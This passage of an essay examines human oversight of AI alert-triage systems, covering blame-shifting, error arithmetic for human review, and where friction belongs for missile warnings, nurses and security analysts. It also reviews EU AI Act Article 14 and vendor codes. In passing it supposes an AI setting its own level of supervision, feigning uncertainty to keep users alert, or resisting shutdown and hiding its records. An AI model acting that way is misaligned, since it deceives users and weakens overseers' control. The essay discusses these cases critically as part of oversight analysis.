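An organisation can satisfy the first premise on paper by keeping someone at the screen to take the blame. Suppose an analyst needs five minutes to investigate an alert, so she can investigate 96 in an eight-hour shift. If her employer has her approve 500 closures a day, she could not have investigated at least 404 of them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who absorb the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Friction could make the analyst's position worse, because if she has to click "I have reviewed the evidence" for each closure, her employer will have 500 records a day to use against her.

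The premise still holds despite this objection if the responsible person can be someone other than the operator. Whoever decides what a filter suppresses should be responsible for what it suppresses, and an operator should be responsible only for errors she had the evidence and time to catch. At Guam, the staff who changed the alert settings and the inspectors who let the change stand would be responsible, not the controller on duty.

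The second premise assumes that people who can overrule a machine will improve its decisions, but they may add more errors than they remove. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it. Suppose a system gets a share *e* of cases wrong. A person catches a share *h* of those errors and wrongly overrules a share *f* of the correct verdicts. Her checking reduces the number of errors only if

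$$e\,h > (1-e)\,f$$

If an AI system is wrong on 1% of cases and a human reviewer catches half of its errors, she reduces total errors only if she wrongly overrules fewer than about one in 200 of its correct verdicts. If the system's error rate falls to 0.1% and she still catches half, the limit is about one in 2,000. This arithmetic supports a commentator quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, who complains that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea".

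But the formula weights all errors equally. If each error she catches would have done 100 times as much harm as a wrong overruling, the limit at 0.1% rises from one in 2,000 to about one in 20. That ratio is realistic when overruling the system only means taking a second look at an alert it dismissed. When overruling means dismissing a real alarm, the wrong overruling does more harm. The premise also doesn't require anyone to check every case. Even a hospital that let software decide alone would need people who could tell whether the software was still working.

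### What checking costs

Few people would deny that detecting errors takes evidence and practice. The objection to the third premise is that getting them may harm patients. If a nurse had to complete a 30-second check before answering each alarm, the delay would eventually kill someone. A doctor who reads scans without AI to keep up her skills may miss cancers that the AI would have helped her find.

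Staff can often avoid the first drawback by taking a reversible action before they check, as SAC's crews did when they started their engines in June 1980. They can avoid the second by practising on stored cases.

The fourth premise is true only of some systems. A nurse who hears fewer alarms has more time to look at her patients, and software can collect log entries that an analyst would never have had time to find. But managers can easily use up the time that triage saves. If a hospital gives each nurse more patients because the wards are quieter, she will have no more time for checking than before.

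### Paternalism and honesty

Someone who accepts all four premises might still reject the conclusion. A system that withholds its best assessment to train its user treats a professional like a student, and if it reports more uncertainty than it has, it deceives her.

Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good. Most friction in alert triage protects somebody else, such as a patient or an airline passenger. A surgical team that has to count its instruments before closing a wound cannot object that the rule is paternalistic, because the patient bears the risk. That objection is much stronger when an adult is using a chatbot to plan her own holiday, and she should be able to turn the friction off.

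Whether friction is dishonest depends on what the user knows. A system can wait for an analyst to record her own judgment before it displays a verdict, as long as she knows about the wait and can skip it in an emergency. Deliberately understating the system's confidence would deceive her and distort a figure she needs to decide what to check. Planted errors are acceptable if people know to expect them and are quickly told which errors were planted, as airport screeners are with fake threats.

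The conclusion also goes further than the premises. They show that people need evidence and practice, but a hospital can provide the practice in a simulator. The AI system mainly contributes evidence, especially about its own decisions.

### What the system should show and what people should decide

An AI triage system should report its uncertainty, disclose which alerts it has suppressed and show evidence against its verdict. This takes little time, but it helps only if people can use the information. "About one in ten alerts like this was real last month" is more useful than "90% confidence", which can mean very little when real events are rare. A list of 9,980 suppressed alerts is too long to be much use, so the system should also count them by reason and location. At Guam, one line reporting that the software was suppressing every alert within 54 miles might have been enough to alert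 someone to the problem.

Contrary evidence is harder to provide, because software that has misclassified a case may also select weak evidence against its own verdict. Chanda and colleagues found a similar problem with citations, which often seemed to support wrong answers. The display should therefore also link to raw data that the AI did not select.

The institution should decide who may overrule the system, how much delay to accept and how many misses to tolerate. These decisions trade one group's interests against another's, and someone has to be accountable for them. An AI system that set its own level of friction would also be deciding how closely people supervise it.

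The more harm an override could do, the more friction it should face. Any nurse or analyst should be able to restore a suppressed alert alone, because a mistake wastes only a few minutes. A change that suppresses a whole class of alerts can hide thousands, so it should face far more friction than restoring a single alert. A hospital or security team could require a written reason, approval from a second person, and an expiry date. An expiry date might have ended the supposedly temporary restriction at Guam before the crash.

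### Three cases

Friction can slow people down before they act on an alert or before they dismiss one. An AI system should preserve it before whichever of these would be worse and harder to undo if it turned out to be a mistake.

| | Missile warning | Night nurse | Security analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | People can recall crews but not missiles | A visit does little harm; a missed emergency may be fatal | People can reopen alerts if they keep the logs |
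| Time available | Minutes | Seconds to minutes | Often hours |
| Independent evidence | Satellites and radars | The patient | Logs, though the filter may have used them too |
| Cost of a miss | Lost forces, or a city if defences fail to fire | Possibly a life | Usually small, occasionally very large |
| Where friction belongs | Before any irreversible action | Before silencing an alarm | On samples and changes to the filter |

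After a missile warning, officers should have to compare the AI's assessment with direct sensor reports before anyone can recommend a launch. On 3 June 1980, NORAD needed three minutes for its first sensor report. That is a tenth of an intercontinental missile's flight time, and nearly a third of the flight time of a submarine-launched missile that arrives in ten minutes. The delay is worth accepting before a launch, but officers can start aircraft engines with much less checking. They should also see the sensor reports before the AI's account, because a polished description of an attack may affect how they read the raw data.

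More friction would help little if the officers had no second source to check. They would use the extra minutes to look at the same screen, and the money would be better spent on another sensor. Missile defence crews may have even less time. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire on the British Tornado. Most of these crews' checking has to happen in advance, through training on false alarms and equipment that shows them which friendly aircraft are nearby.

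A night nurse should face no extra step before she answers an alarm. If she has 60 in a shift and must spend 30 seconds explaining each response, she loses half an hour with patients. The silence button is a better place for friction. If she presses it from the doorway, the monitor could sound again a minute later unless the reading has returned to normal. This would give her a reason to look at the patient without adding paperwork.

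Her hospital must also decide which alarms a filter may suppress. At the rates Syed and Yasaei reported, their filter would silence about four genuine alarms for every 1,000 alarms, true or false. A unit with 20 such alarms a night and the same mix of true and false ones would miss a genuine alarm about every 12 nights. That may be tolerable for brief, harmless changes in rhythm, but not for a stopped heart. For the most dangerous alarms, the software could leave the sound on and add "possible loose sensor" to the screen.

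An analyst with 5,000 low-stakes alerts a day cannot check them all, because even at one minute each they would take 83 hours. If she reviews 50 randomly chosen closed alerts a day, at five minutes each, she needs just over four hours. After 60 working days she will have reviewed 3,000, the sample size in the earlier calculation. Keeping the logs matters more than adding a confirmation button, because she can reopen a wrongly closed alert only if its evidence still exists.

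If the AI filter decides which alerts are low-stakes, it may put the first sign of a serious intrusion in the group that nobody examines. The security team should list its most important accounts and machines itself, and send suspicious alerts about them to an analyst regardless of the AI's classification.

### What the law and the developers ask for

The EU's AI Act addresses automation bias by name. Article 14, as amended to July 2026 according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design AI systems that the law classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output.

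The experiments with Skitka's students and the airline pilots showed that awareness alone is a weak safeguard. Article 14's requirements on understanding and detecting errors are more promising, because overseers cannot meet them without usable evidence. Article 14 contains little about practice, although another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with suitable training. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the Act's division of responsibility between providers and the organisations that use their systems as asymmetric. That matters because a provider can design a good display, but the hospital decides how many patients each nurse watches.

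Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, requiring two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation is important because Skitka's pairs worked together and made about as many errors as students working alone. But lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where they consider it disproportionate.

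None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the annotated online text *Article 14*, so the nurse's filter could come under Article 14 then. The Act excludes purely military systems, so it will not cover the missile warning. Software used only for cybersecurity will often fall outside the high-risk category.

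Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house MAI models on 14 September 2026. Its main objective is "that humans must retain meaningful control over AI" (Tilo, 2026, *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*). According to Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, the models must never resist correction or shutdown, and must not hide information from human auditors or obscure the record of their actions. They must also fail at a task rather than meaningfully violate the code. The code also requires them to make their reasoning visible (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*) and communicate in ways people can understand (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*).

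These provisions help someone who has already decided to look or intervene, but they would not make an overworked analyst open the record. Microsoft's design guidance, *Responsible AI*, is closer to the argument for friction. It tells designers to add friction points that make people think critically before they act on AI output, and to make sources easy to verify. Hennis reports that Microsoft is not training models on the draft code and plans a revised version towards the end of 2026, which will guide development from 2027.

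In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to be open about its confidence and to encourage only reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. If Claude gives less than its full help, it should say so rather than pass off a weaker answer as its best. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to express uncertainty when it matters, especially in high-stakes situations where people may rely too heavily on an answer. A triage system that feigned doubt to keep a nurse alert would conflict with both documents, but one that openly waited for her judgment before showing its verdict probably would not.
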